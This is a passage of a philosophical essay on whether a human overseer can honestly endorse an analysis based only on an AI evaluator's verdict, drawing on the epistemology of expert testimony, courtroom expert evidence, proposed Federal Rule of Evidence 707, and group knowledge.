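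Matilda's knowledge is *second-hand* because it comes entirely from testimony, and *isolated* because she knows almost nothing else that bears on whether the diagnosis is right. Lackey still counts it as knowledge, since Nancy is reliable and Matilda has good reason to trust her. But Derek could fairly feel "epistemically cheated" if he learned that his oncologist had no other basis for the diagnosis. Matilda's duty to explain the diagnosis comes with her role, so Lackey sees no such problem if Matilda mentions it to her husband over dinner, leaving confidentiality aside.

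Even in the track-record variant, an overseer who writes "this analysis is sound" has only isolated, second-hand support for that claim, because the record is about the evaluator and other analyses rather than this one. She may be in a worse position than Matilda, since it is doubtful that a 93% record gives her knowledge at all.

One objection to Lackey is that Matilda doesn't know that Derek has cancer. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, agrees with Lackey that Matilda shouldn't assert the diagnosis, but argues that an oncologist who really knew it would know what his cancer was like and could draw conclusions from it. If Derek asked whether he needed surgery, Matilda would have to say that she didn't know. This seems to ask too much, since people can know that a bridge is closed without knowing why or for how long. Derek could presumably learn from a doctor that he has cancer,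 although he could infer much less from it than Matilda could.

In *Norms of Assertion*, Carter and Gordon (2011) instead conclude from Lackey's cases that some assertions call for a certain type of understanding rather than knowledge. This fits the overseer well, because the board could still ask her why the analysis was sound, however good the evaluator became.

Bird and Hills (2024) offer the most thorough opposition in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. They don't share Lackey's intuition that Matilda does something wrong. (Hills is the philosopher who listed six abilities that understanding requires.) They describe a family doctor who orders blood tests for a patient because she suspects a lingering infection. The lab's results show instead that he is anaemic, and she tells him so. They think she has done nothing wrong, even though her knowledge is isolated and second-hand.

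Lackey might reply that a family doctor can't be expected to interpret the blood data herself. So Bird and Hills add Sarah, a haematologist who can. When the analysis is straightforward, her lab sends her only the result, and increasingly an automated system does this work. When the data are hard to interpret, the lab sends her the data as well. In the straightforward cases she would always reach the same result as the lab, so checking would waste her time. Bird and Hills think she can properly rely on the lab's word when she tells a patient that he is anaemic.

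They also argue more broadly that Lackey's rule would sometimes let an expert assert one thing but not something else that follows from it. They add that experts in science and medicine often assert things on colleagues' word because they divide up the work.

Sarah's case is a good model for signing based on a machine's verdict, but it sets a high standard. Her lab can tell which tests are straightforward, and she would agree with it every time on those. The overseer's evaluator disagreed with the specialists about 16 of 200 analyses, and the record contains no evidence that it can tell easy analyses from hard ones. If it could, and if specialists always agreed with it about the easy ones, the overseer could sign those with a clear conscience.

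Bird and Hills also offer a better explanation of another of Lackey's cases. John Smith, a NASA manager who has neglected his duty to monitor the space shuttle's operation, tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the shuttle Challenger, with only a co-worker's word for it. Bird and Hills compare him with Jada Jones, an engineer who advises a committee against using O-rings in a new nuclear reactor. When a member asks for an example of a failure, she mentions Challenger, which she knows about only from colleagues. Nobody would object to her answer. They suggest the difference is that the congressional committee invited Smith to use his expertise on the question he answered secondhand. His duty came from what the committee could expect of him, not from a higher standard that applies to everything experts say.

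This doesn't excuse the overseer, because the board has asked her whether the analysis is sound. But it does mean she can meet her obligation either by judging the analysis herself or by making sure the board doesn't think she has.

### What she can truthfully sign

In the track-record variant, she could write:

> The evaluator reported no serious flaw. Specialists checked 200 of its earlier verdicts, and 12 of its 168 passes were wrong. I have compared those analyses with this one and think they are similar enough for the record to apply. I have not assessed the argument myself.

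The third sentence is her own judgment, and she should be able to defend it. In the bare-verdict variant, she could write only that the evaluator reported no serious flaw and that she had no evidence of how often it was right. In the reasons variant, she could add that she had followed the argument from the two assumptions to the conclusion and found it convincing. She would also have to say she hadn't confirmed that anyone ran the tests.

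These statements do not show what she believes. She may be confident that the analysis is sound and still have no right to present this as her own finding, much as Hopkins thinks a friend may make an opinion about a film available to a person who is still unable to use it. A single "approved" box on a form would hide this difference, so the company should ask separately what she checked and what she took on the evaluator's word.

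### Judges and juries

Courts have long faced a similar problem. They hear expert witnesses because judges and jurors lack the necessary expertise, then ask the same judges and jurors to decide which expert is right. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the expert witness's role a paradox. Judges are supposed to stop misleading experts from fooling the jury, but may be unable to tell sound testimony from unsound.

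The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that such decisions are often arbitrary.

1. Judges and jurors who aren't scientists don't understand the aims and methods of science well enough to assess competing experts on the merits.
2. They therefore rely on signs of expertise such as credentials, reputation and demeanour.
3. These signs don't give them a good enough reason to believe one expert over the other, so their choice is arbitrary as a way of finding the truth.
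4. A legal decision that rests on an arbitrary choice is not legally justified.

Brewer called the norm behind the last step *intellectual due process*. A defendant could have a lawyer, a fair hearing and an impartial jury, and still lose because the jurors preferred one chemist's manner to another's. *No Need to Toss a Coin* uses the same norm to examine later proposals for dealing with conflicting experts.

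The third step is the weakest. Even a poor sign of expertise is better than a coin toss if it points to the right expert more often than not. If the expert with better credentials were right in 60% of disputes, following credentials would not be arbitrary. It might even meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", though it would fall far short of the criminal standard. But jurors would need evidence for the 60% figure, and they seldom get any at trial. Brewer's argument is therefore more convincing about deference without a track record than about all deference.

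Other replies accept the problem and propose changing the task. The law professor Edward Cheng proposes that judges and juries follow the consensus of the scientific community instead of assessing the experts' reliability. Jurors would then openly endorse a source rather than pretend to judge the science. They would still have to find out which community was relevant and what it thought, and Levy would doubt that novices can do this well. *Expertise on Trial* proposes instead that judicial officers with expertise in the field decide issues that involve scientific testimony, so that someone with authority would judge the matter, though not an ordinary judge or juror.

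### Proposed Rule 707

The problem is harder when the expert is a machine. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that presents an expert's opinion must show that the opinion is based on sufficient facts and that the expert applied reliable methods reliably. The rule covers an expert's use of AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a witness without expertise repeats an AI's conclusion. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

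The federal judiciary's evidence committee has been working on a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. This witness is in the same position as the overseer in the bare-verdict variant. The proposed rule would require the program's output to meet the standards of Rule 702, as if a human expert had given the opinion.

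After mixed public comments, the committee revised its draft in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, courts would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, courts should usually exclude the result, but an expert could overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low. Like Durán, the committee would accept evidence of reliability in place of transparency, though it normally wants a person to present and defend that evidence.

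Some critics think the rule covers too much. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the published version could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. The published version exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, but the line between AI and other software is harder to draw. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who advised the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to draw that line.

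Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. The evidence committee declined to recommend it in May 2026, and the committee above it took no action in June. The revised version would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

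Even if the rule took effect, it would protect jurors from unreliable systems without helping them judge the matter. A judge, who usually isn't an expert either, would decide whether they could hear the evidence. If the judge admitted it, the jurors would face a conclusion from a system that nobody could cross-examine. The committee's note suggests telling them that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning is sensible, but it doesn't tell them how likely the evidence in front of them is to be wrong.

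The legal debate also raises the question of whether an AI's verdict is testimony or an instrument reading. The rule against *hearsay* restricts the use of statements made outside court, partly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. The committee thinks this rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin seems to disagree, judging by his title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. That nobody can cross-examine an AI could equally be a reason to exclude its statements.

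### The group, or the pair, as the knower

Perhaps the knower is a group or institution rather than an individual. *Expertise on Trial* treats the court as the knower, rather than the judge or the jurors. Hardwig offered two possibilities for large scientific teams: either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. In the overseer's case, the knower might be the company, including its specialists and their records, or the overseer and the evaluator together, as in the hybrid agents that Ferrario and colleagues describe.

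Together, the overseer and the evaluator do surprisingly well on the answerability account. When the colleague raises the logging server, the overseer can pass his objection to the evaluator. If the evaluator reports a serious flaw, she can withdraw her approval. The two of them can defend the verdict and revise it for a relevant reason, though she couldn't have done either alone.

But the thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* argues that language models can't contribute to a group's understanding, because they understand only in a metaphorical sense. It allows that one can be a credible expert in limited circumstances. If the thesis is right, the pair may know that the analysis is sound without understanding why any better than the overseer does.

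Making an evaluator part of one's mind also conflicts with overseeing it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's memory if, among other things, he always had it with him and automatically believed what he read in it. An overseer who automatically believed an evaluator's verdicts would come closer to meeting these conditions, but she would no longer be checking the verdicts.

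Whether a person's own judgment is part of what she and an AI evaluator know as a pair depends on what would change without her. If she always follows the evaluator, the pair is right exactly as often as the evaluator alone. The pair might know a good deal, but none of it would depend on her judgment of the analyses. If she instead made up her mind first and the pair accepted only the verdicts she agreed with, her judgment would affect what the pair accepted.

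Members of a group can each contribute to what the group knows without being able to check all of it, as the physicists who measured the charmed particles could. *Expertise on Trial* would similarly provide the court with officers who can assess the science. The overseer could do the part of the work she is able to do, such as looking for what the analysis leaves out or deciding how much damage counts as serious. She would have judged that part herself, but she would still be taking the evaluator's word for the rest, even if the company as a whole knew that the analysis was sound.
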